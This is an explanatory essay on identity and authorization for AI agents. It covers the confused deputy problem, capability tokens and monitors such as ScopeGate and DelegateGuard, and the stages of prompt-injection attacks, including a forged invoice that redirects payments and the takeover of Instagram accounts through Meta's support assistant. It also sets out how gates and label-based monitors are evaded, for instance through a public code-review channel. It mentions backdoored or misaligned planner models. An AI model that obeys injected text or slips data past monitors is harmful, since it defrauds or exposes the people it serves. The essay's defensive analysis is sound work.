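The six candidates leave out the company that trained the model. That company's influence was central to a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. A department memo warned that Anthropic could disable the model or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations.

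Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving.

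In September the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), for the government. The court relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, some of which had stopped the model from performing tasks that government users requested. The statute covers sabotage of an information-technology product, malicious additions to it, theft of its data, and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports a 2-1 vote and quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

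The judges disagreed about whether motive matters. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's critique of the ruling, quotes the majority as considering what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. The ruling may not be final, because the full court would probably rehear the case, as Morse argued in November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

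Program identity can address the fear that a supplier will alter a model in the middle of an operation. If the department keeps a digest of the weights it tested, it can detect any substitution. A digest can't reveal restrictions that were in the weights from the start, because it shows only whether the weights have changed. Only testing can find those refusals, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the government's record didn't discuss why testing would fall short. The court's order also describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency used the commercial version of Claude, while national-security users had a separate one, so the name "Claude" did not identify the model closely enough to predict what it would refuse.

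The invoice company is probably in a weaker position than the Pentagon. If it uses a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, it cannot fingerprint the weights and must rely on the version name the supplier reports.

### How companies register agents

Identity vendors have begun to offer accounts designed for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, extends the Entra directory, where organisations keep their staff and software accounts. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has a unique identifier, a display name and a blueprint, the template used to create it. It can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint obtains access tokens for it. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint prevents all the identities made from it from authenticating.

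This works well for the ten copies, because the company could create ten identities from one blueprint, then disable one after a suspicious payment or all ten after finding a fault they share. It works less well for sub-agents that last only seconds. Microsoft warns that requests may fail when software creates these objects in quick succession, and it limits some outside platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint. For these reasons, a developer may well let sub-agents share their parent's identity.

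In Auth0's *Agent as Principal*, which is in early access, one agent can span several software clients, each with its own credentials, whereas one Entra blueprint produces many identities. The Auth0 agent keeps the same identifier whether it is acting for a user or running unattended. Both products treat the agent as something close to the account, and neither company lists the model among the basic parts of the identity. An administrator could therefore replace the model without changing the registration.

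Kalyanasundaram proposes a fuller record, with the agent's purpose, its model version, a trust tier and a "liable party", meaning the human or team accountable for its behaviour. Retiring an agent would also remove its sub-agents' identities. The model version field would help only if somebody kept it accurate. An attested digest would be more reliable where the company has access to the weights.

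Chan, Kolt and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), were more concerned with outsiders who have to deal with an agent. They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that other parties could use to look up information linked to it. They compared this to an aircraft's identifier, which leads to facts about that aircraft and others of the same type. A supplier who received a strange message from the invoice agent could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. Chan and colleagues thought such identifiers most worthwhile where an AI system can have large effects, for instance by making financial transactions.

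### Two accounts and one model

Separation of duties depends directly on how one counts agents. It is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive operation, and Ferraiolo and colleagues give its purpose as preventing any individual from being able to commit fraud single-handedly. In their standard, the basic form is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a number, at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from the set. Formally, for every subset t of rs that contains at least n roles,

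⋂ { users assigned to r : r ∈ t } = ∅.

In the example, one role requests expenditures and another approves them. With both roles in the set and n = 2, no user can hold both.

Suppose the invoice company registers a second agent to approve the payments that the first one proposes. This satisfies the formula because neither account holds both roles. But the standard defined a user as a human being, so the rule applied to people. If one clerk secretly controlled both accounts, an auditor would reject the arrangement even though it satisfied the formula. An auditor could object to two accounts that run the same model for much the same reason.

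Two people protect the company partly because collusion is risky. A dishonest clerk has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse and report the approach. Honest clerks also tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model offer much less of either protection. Wording that a forger uses to deceive one copy will probably deceive the other. And if the model tends to let a certain kind of payment through, both copies share that tendency, so the payment can pass without any communication between them.

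The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that each checker misses a fraud, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same frauds. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 1% of frauds independently, together they miss 0.01%, or one forged invoice in 10,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they miss 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505, or about 50 forged invoices in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single checker. The second checker then halves the number of missed frauds, when the company may have expected it to divide that number by a hundred. Even a correlation of 0.01 lets roughly twice as many frauds past both checkers as independence would.

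Researchers have measured shared errors between different models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one dataset of 349 models, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. In another dataset, two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a company that upgrades its second checker may make it somewhat less independent of the first.

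Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These agreement rates are not values of ρ, and they don't transfer directly to invoices. A fraud check usually has two possible answers, approve or reject, so two checkers that both miss a fraud agree automatically. The company needs to know how often they fail on the same case. The Colombian results offer some evidence on this, since all 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 independent models each got half the questions wrong, they would all fail on about 0.003%. Difficult questions may explain some of the shared failures, but a skilful forgery is also difficult for every checker to detect.

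The majority-vote result is too pessimistic for separation of duties, because an approver has a veto. If both agents must consent to a payment, one correct objection stops it. The drawback is more false alarms, since either agent can also block a genuine bill.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that a company could adapt. The measure is the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. For two checkers that each miss 1% of frauds, the ratio is about 0.5% if their misses are independent and about 34% if the correlation is 0.5. The company could estimate the ratio by giving both agents test forgeries, though it would need thousands to see enough misses. The choice of forgeries also matters because, according to the paper, some questions have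 a wrong answer that most models tend to give, which raises agreement for every pair.

Using models from two vendors should help somewhat, but giving the checkers different evidence is likely to help more. The approving agent could ignore the supplier's email and compare the bank details with a record that the supplier confirmed by telephone. A few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison. Either way, the forger's wording would reach only one of the two checkers. The company's separation rule could require the two accounts to use different models and read different evidence. To enforce the model requirement, the company would need a registry of which model each account runs.

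## The confused deputy: authority used for the wrong party

The payment service can use an account name to identify which agent submitted a payment, but not whose wishes the agent was carrying out. A forger who gets the invoice agent to pay a false bill needs no account, password or role at the company. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

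### The compiler at Tymshare

The term comes from Norm Hardy, who in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers could run a FORTRAN compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The accident happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To permit this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
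2. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records.
3. The compiler let each user name a file to receive optional debugging output.
4. One user typed (SYSX)BILL as the name of that file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL. The operating system found the license and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had permission to run the compiler, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so every permission check passed. The operating system did not check whether the user could write to the billing file, because the request to open it came from the compiler.

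Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write user output anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody else granted the compiler its license.

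Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each.

The license is an example of ambient authority, which a program gets from the identity it runs under and exercises just by naming a resource. Anyone could type a file name, but the right to write to the file came from the compiler's identity and applied to every name the compiler passed on, regardless of who supplied it. The classic solution is a capability, a single token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

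Agents often collect ambient authority from several sources. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal for agents from the security vendor Semgrep, describes a client connected to separate servers for files, databases, email and shell commands. The language model can use every tool from every server, so text in an email can trigger a shell command. The invoice agent is a smaller example, since text in the mailbox can lead to a change in the supplier database.

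### Four conditions and an invoice

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) the right to perform operation o on resource r. Priv(U) and Priv(D) are the sets of rights that each of them has. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U),
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),
3. U sends a request to D, and
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

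| Element | Hardy's compiler | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| User U | A Tymshare customer | A forger with an email account |
| Deputy D | The FORTRAN compiler | The invoice agent |
| Right (o, r) | Write to (SYSX)BILL | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Request | A command containing a file name | An invoice with a note asking for the details to be updated before payment |
| Consequence | The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent edits the record and pays the forger |

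The forger's note is an indirect prompt injection, because the forger plants it in material that the agent fetches for someone else.

Read literally, the four conditions also cover an honest invoice. A genuine supplier has no permission to submit payments, the agent does, and the agent pays because the supplier sent a bill. Gallo's model can handle this case if a party's rights include the operations it is entitled to *cause*, even those it cannot perform itself. The honest supplier is entitled to cause a payment of the $800 it is owed, and the forger is not entitled to cause anything. But then the company has to know who is entitled to cause what, and the payment service receives only the agent's account name.

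*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what task it serves. By its definition, an indirect prompt injection succeeds when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't fit the user's task. To verify that this happened, a defender must know which text the agent was acting on. Siu and colleagues point out that the defender can't look this up and has to infer it from the workings of a neural network. At Tymshare, by contrast, an engineer could have traced the file name that caused the damage to the user's command.

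The second half of their test is also hard to apply to invoices because updating a supplier's bank details looks like part of paying suppliers.

### From a faulty call to a way of reading

Tymshare repaired its compiler by adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. Hardy thought this was a poor general solution, because some programs needed more than two authorities and the changes spread through the system. But in the compiler, the fix applied at the one point where the code opened the user's file, and it worked for any name a user might type.

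The invoice agent has no corresponding point. Suppose its software required the agent to state with each tool call whether it was acting for the company or a supplier. The model would write that statement after reading the forger's email, so the email could influence both the statement and the payment.

David C develops this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025). Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, and a careless website pastes it into a query, so the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

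A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream and predicts the next token, a short piece of text. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix comparable to parameterised queries. Marking external text as data or training the model to give it less weight can lower the risk, but the underlying technology still makes no such distinction. Blocking known phrases is even less effective because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

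*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports this account with laboratory evidence. It used probes to measure which source a model internally attributes text to, and found that models rely on how the text sounds, even when a label identifies its true source. Text that imitated a trusted source had much the same internal representation as text that really came from it. One attack based on this succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, while the baselines almost never succeeded. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any output, also predicted whether an attack would succeed.

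David C advises assuming that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and limiting the tools with ordinary code. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the invoice agent could not edit a record or make a payment after opening an email from a stranger. This would stop the forger, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills that suppliers emailed, unless the company moved payment to a separate component.

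### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined specific versions of three public code bases: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. (The "capabilities" of the title are the tools available to an agent, not unforgeable tokens.) In each, he looked for a check that runs between the model's tool call and its execution, examines the values in the call, always gives the same answer for the same call, and refuses any call it can't confirm is allowed.

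None of the three had such a check by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually confirm that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends it an error message and raises no security alert. The Stripe toolkit limits which kinds of action an agent can take, but within those limits it forwards the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. A correctly formatted bank account number therefore passes whether it belongs to the supplier or to a forger.

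The frameworks leave authorization to the developer, who can add human approval or other checks, so these are not exactly bugs. But a developer who relies on the defaults has built a confused deputy. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

His remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It blocks calls that use a tool the operator hasn't listed, a restricted argument outside an approved set, or an amount above a ceiling. If the policy requires it, a call must also include a key that prevents duplicates. ScopeGate also blocks the call if any error occurs. In the main demonstration, a simulated compromised model issued a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call against a mock payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call because the account was not on the approved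 list.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of evasions. This set had exposed a fault in an earlier prototype, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". Every comparison with this special value is false, so the check for amounts above the ceiling did not stop the payment. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack the gate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and all failed.

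The gate allowed all ten legitimate calls, which is weak evidence that it rarely blocks honest users. A gate that blocked one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may derive from the model's output, even indirectly, because the injection that corrupts a call could then corrupt the rule for judging it. The invoice company therefore can't rely on the supplier database, the obvious source of approved accounts, while the invoice agent can edit it. A forger could have the agent change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account, and the gate would find a match. The company must either take away the agent's permission to change bank details or keep the approved accounts somewhere the agent cannot write.

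ScopeGate's ceiling also applies to one call at a time, so, like the company's own $5,000 limit, it does not cap the total.

### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. In a video described in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the attacker disguised their location to match the target's, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a password reset button appeared. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked this method to takeovers of the Obama White House and Sephora accounts.

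The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Some of those people may have reset their own passwords, which is why Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska describes its count for that state as an upper bound. Two-factor authentication blocked the final login on accounts that used it.

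Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path that should have confirmed that the email address belonged to the account. The incident still meets all four of Gallo's conditions: the attacker had no right to reset the password, the support system had that right, the attacker asked for a reset, and the system sent the link.

Experts in a Reuters story carried by Inside Retail called this prompt injection, while Simon Willison thought it hardly qualified (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Willison has the better case. The attackers typed an ordinary request into a channel meant for such requests, rather than hiding an instruction in a document, so the assistant had no need to mistake data for a command. The fault was closer to Hardy's than to the invoice forger's, and the repair was similar to Hardy's. *Meta confirms thousands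 of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code path that allowed the resets, and planned to repair the email check before relaunching the tool.

This supports the view that agents need only ordinary security done well. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* agrees that the gap was ordinary, but argues that such gaps used to matter less because a person reviewed requests first. A support worker might have wondered why a stranger wanted to change a celebrity's email address. This is plausible, though human support staff also fall for convincing stories, and Meta had intended code to be the barrier.

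The article's solution is to require a session authenticated as the account's owner. This would work for most actions but not for account recovery, because the people who need it are locked out. Meta's planned check against the email address on file would help those who can still read their email. Anyone who has lost access to both the account and the email address would still need a person or system to judge whether the account is theirs.

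### Teaching the deputy whom to obey

Many developers prefer to make the deputy harder to confuse. One method is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources whose instructions may conflict, much as a principal hierarchy does. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea. It counts a prompt injection as a failure of the hierarchy whenever the injection makes a model act against a higher-ranked instruction. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for strengthening the hierarchy in frontier models.

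Anthropic included a related scheme in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The constitution names three kinds of "principals" that Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic generally comes first and users last, although the order is not absolute. The invoice company would be an operator. Its suppliers would not be principals, so a request inside an invoice should carry no authority of its own.

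A model that followed such a ranking perfectly would stop the invoice forger but would not have protected the Instagram accounts, because the attackers there were users asking for a service the operator had chosen to offer. A ranking settles conflicts between sources, and nothing in the assistant's reported instructions conflicted with the request.

Models don't follow the ranking perfectly. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed, and another from the same year that a claim of expertise or similar authority was enough to override the hierarchy in deployed systems. Newer and larger models probably do better. In tests by Mellafe Zuvic, 15 flagship models attempted an unauthorised action in 18.9%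 of trials on average, compared with 60.3% for 12 cheaper models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The wording of the attack also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the injected request was crude and in 45.9% when it looked like a necessary part of the user's task, as a forger's note about new bank details would.

A more ambitious proposal makes access control part of the agent's reasoning. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask an agent to summarise a confidential financial report. The agent considers who is asking and why, then gives the manager the full figures and the analyst an overview without client names. A rule that can only allow or refuse the request could not give the analyst a partial answer.

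The objection to all these schemes is that they rely on the model to guard itself. A requester should not be able to bypass a reference monitor, but here the model that makes the request also judges whether it is proper. An email that corrupts the model's reading therefore corrupts its judgement too. Li and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that making the main model responsible for its own security would leave it highly susceptible to attack, and they call for a separate reasoning engine. They also consider building the engine into the model through further training, which would give up most of that separation. Even a separate engine has to read the context, and if it is another language model, the forger's wording may deceive both.

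Companies do let clerks guard themselves in this sense, since a clerk decides which invoices look suspicious and then pays the rest. But a clerk who pays a forged bill may lose their job, and a forger who deceives one clerk must start again with the next. An attacker can try an agent many times at almost no cost. If the invoice agent ignores 99% of injected instructions and a forger sends 500 differently worded invoices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the agent ignores 99.9%, the chance is still about 39%.

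These figures suggest that training is a poor substitute for a gate, though it still reduces how often the gate is needed. But a gate cannot distinguish a forger's new account number from a real supplier's, so when a supplier changes banks, ScopeGate would refuse the payment until someone outside the agent had confirmed the new account, perhaps by calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

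## Capabilities: what they repair and what they still assume

Hardy concluded that Tymshare's problem was more fundamental than a missing check, because the compiler received the name of the file to write to through one mechanism and permission to write there through another. A capability removes this separation by combining the name and the permission in one token.

In Hardy's redesign, the compiler permanently holds a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, for the file where that output should go. The compiler writes statistics using the first capability and debugging output using the second, so it never handles a file name. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and can't make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

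Ordinary computers already work this way in places. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` still runs with all the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority to copy the file.

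The invoice agent works like `cp`. It reads an account number in an email and sends money there using the company's general authority to pay. In a capability design, the purchasing department could create an $800 token for each $800 order and send the token to the supplier. The supplier would return it with the invoice, and the agent would present it to the payment service. The agent would need no spending authority of its own, and a forger who had received no order would have no token to send. The scheme is harder to apply to electricity and other bills whose amount nobody knows in advance.

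### Four ways to get a reference

The object-capability model extends this idea to a whole system. An object here is a unit of code with its own private state, such as a running program, and objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, defines a capability as a reference to anything other than plain data. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

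- *Initial conditions:* Bob already has the reference when the system starts.
- *Parenthood:* Bob creates Carol, and at that moment has the only reference to Carol.
- *Endowment:* Alice has a reference to Carol, creates Bob, and gives Bob the reference at creation.
- *Introduction:* Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

Miller and Shapiro's summary is that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, neither group can create one.

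The company could use these rules to split its agent into a reader, which has access to the mailbox, and a payer, which has access to the payment service. A forged email cannot give the reader a reference to the payment service, however persuasive it is. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the reader behaves, so it applies to a language model as fully as to any other program.

Using capabilities with a language model requires the system to keep them separate from text. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) rebut a long-standing claim that capability systems cannot stop authority from spreading. They trace the claim to an assumption that a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. That is true when a capability is just a secret string, but most capability systems store capabilities apart from data. If a token is in a language model's context, it is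 text that an attacker can ask the model to repeat in a reply. The surrounding software should therefore hold the tokens and let the model refer to them by number. Capability operating systems do the same for ordinary programs, which refer to capabilities by their position in a protected list.

### Permission and authority

Even without a reference to the payment service, the reader could do harm through the payer. A forger who controls the reader could have it write "pay $800 to this account", and if the payer complies, the forger has made a payment.

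Miller uses such cases to show how far authority can exceed permission. In his example, Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file and Bob does not, but Bob is allowed to talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has the authority to change the file without permission to do so. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour.

Computing Bob's eventual authority exactly is intractable because it depends on what programs will do. Miller offers two safe overestimates:

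eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-only bound.

The topology-only bound is what the references allow if every program along the way cooperates in the worst possible way. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it accounts for the known behaviour of some of those programs. Capability engineers rely on this tighter bound when they place a small program between an untrusted program and a valuable resource.

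Suppose the payer is fifty lines of code that pay only accounts on a list the reader cannot edit. An analyst can read the code and conclude that the reader has no authority to pay a stranger. If the payer is a language model, nobody can say with comparable confidence what it will refuse, so the analyst has to assume that the reader can cause anything the payer can do. Splitting the agent would then have cut the reader's permissions to a single mailbox without reducing the authority the analyst must assume it has. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege means least permission or least authority, and in this case the analyst can show only that the split reduces permission.

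### A token for one invoice

A capability's holder can also pass on a narrower version of it, which is called attenuation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Someone who sees the code cannot feasibly work out the key.

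Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues a token for supplier 212. The token grows as follows:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)  
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = supplier 212")  
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount = $800")  
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "invoice = 7731")

Each added condition is a *caveat*. The holder receives the token number, the list of caveats and only the latest code. Anyone with s₂ can tie the token to invoice 7731 by computing s₃. Someone who receives only s₃ can't remove that condition, because they can't recover s₂ from it. When the token comes back with a payment request, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks every caveat against the request. If someone has deleted the $800 limit, the codes don't match and the service refuses the payment.

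A forger's email might persuade the agent to request $5,000 for another account, but the payment service would reject the request because this token doesn't cover it. The worst the agent could do with the token is mistime the $800 payment owed to supplier 212. To prevent a second payment, the service would also have to record that it had paid invoice 7731.

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief could use this one, but the money would still go to supplier 212. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as proof from the company's telephone-verification system that a clerk had confirmed the supplier's bank details that week.

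Developers are adapting such tokens for agents. In *CAPMAS* (2026), an orchestrating agent narrows a macaroon to a company's project data before passing it to another agent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed "mandates" with expiry times let agents make narrowly specified payments while the user is away. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, argues that macaroon caveats are too simple to express time limits, budgets or constraints on a tool's parameters. This seems overstated, since Birgisson and colleagues expected macaroons to carry time limits and to restrict the arguments of requests. Budgets are harder because the service has to keep a running total.

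### Choosing the right token

An agent that does a day's work needs many tokens and has to use each one for the right purpose. Miller and colleagues argue that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee one. The deputy must still "maintain the association between each authority and its intended purpose". They compare this to labelling each key as it arrives. Someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens can still become a confused deputy.

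In Hardy's compiler, the programmer specifies in code which capability to use for each purpose. One line sends statistics through one capability, and another sends debugging output through the other. A reviewer can check both lines, and nothing the user types can swap them. In an agent, the model selects the capability each time, based on a context that may include an attacker's text. The attacker cannot forge token 3, but may be able to write an email that leads the model to use token 3 instead of token 2.

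The harm an agent can do depends on how much each token lets it decide. Suppose the agent has 30 tokens, each for one invoice, one payee and one amount. Whatever order it uses them in, the company pays 30 bills it owes. If the agent also has a token for refunds of up to $5,000 to any account, one bad choice can cost $5,000. Attenuation moves decisions from the agent to whoever issues the tokens. The one-invoice tokens move nearly all of them, but then someone else must match bills to orders, which may be the work the company wanted the agent to do.

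Besides being misled by an email, a model might choose badly because its aims conflict with the company's or because someone tampered with it before delivery. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a planted backdoor and an injected instruction both end in a proposed tool call, so a gate that checks calls can treat them alike. That works for calls the policy forbids. Among permitted calls, a planner with conflicting aims is probably more dangerous than a forger, because the planner can see every token available to it, while the forger usually has to guess.

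### DelegateGuard

A recent system shows how far capabilities can contain such choices. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor for agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents. A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's request into a grant,

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the set of data labels the holder may carry, O the permitted operations, and S the permitted sinks (places where data may go). The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether anyone has revoked the grant.

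When an agent proposes an action, the monitor compares the actor hₐ, purpose pₐ, operation oₐ, labels Lₐ and sink sₐ with the grant. It permits the action only if

hₐ = h, pₐ ≤ p, oₐ ∈ O, Lₐ ⊆ L, sₐ ∈ S,

and nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. The expression pₐ ≤ p means that pₐ is the same purpose or part of it, as formatting a summary is part of summarising a contract. An agent with grant G can create a child grant G′ only if

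p′ ≤ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker is permitted to send data only in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

The monitor checks the purpose field by comparing strings, so it cannot establish why an agent requests an action. In tests, attacks that exploited the wording of purposes failed because the labels and sinks in the grant still applied.

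The main benchmark covers five workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. Attacks arrive through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The goal of each attack is to send data outside, widen an agent's authority, or act after the user has cancelled the task. Combining the five workflows, three channels and three goals gives 45 attacked instances. The small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. Stronger models might well have proposed fewer. The blocking was guaranteed in advance, as Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, because each attack broke a rule that the monitor checks.

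In a more demanding multi-turn study, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged free-form messages, learned when the monitor refused an action, and could revise their plan once. Combining five workflows, three arrangements of agents and three attack channels gave 45 attacked runs, and the study also included 45 ordinary runs. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 (84.4%) to 9 (20%), and all 45 ordinary runs finished their task with the monitor in place.

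All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. There were nine attacked code-review runs, one for each combination of three arrangements and three channels, so DelegateGuard stopped none of them. It stopped every attack in the other four workflows, which brings the overall leak rate to 0.20. A company whose agents mostly write in public should expect a much higher rate.

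### An allowed channel that outsiders can see

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the failure in code review affects a whole class of monitors. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and lineage of grants, and ignores the content and volume of the data. If an active grant allows a sink that outsiders can observe, there is an execution in which an agent sends arbitrary secret content through that sink and the monitor permits it.

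The proof is short:

1. Since the grant allows s, there is some harmless message that the monitor lets a holder h send to s, for purpose p, by operation o, with labels L.
2. Replace the harmless message with a secret one, and keep h, p, o, L, s and the lineage the same.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on the things that stayed the same, so it permits the secret message too.
4. Anyone observing s can now read the secret. ∎

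The proof applies equally to a clerk with permission to post comments, since nothing in it refers to language models. But a reviewer can often read a conventional program's code and see what will go into each comment, whereas an agent composes the comment at runtime, perhaps after reading an attacker's instructions.

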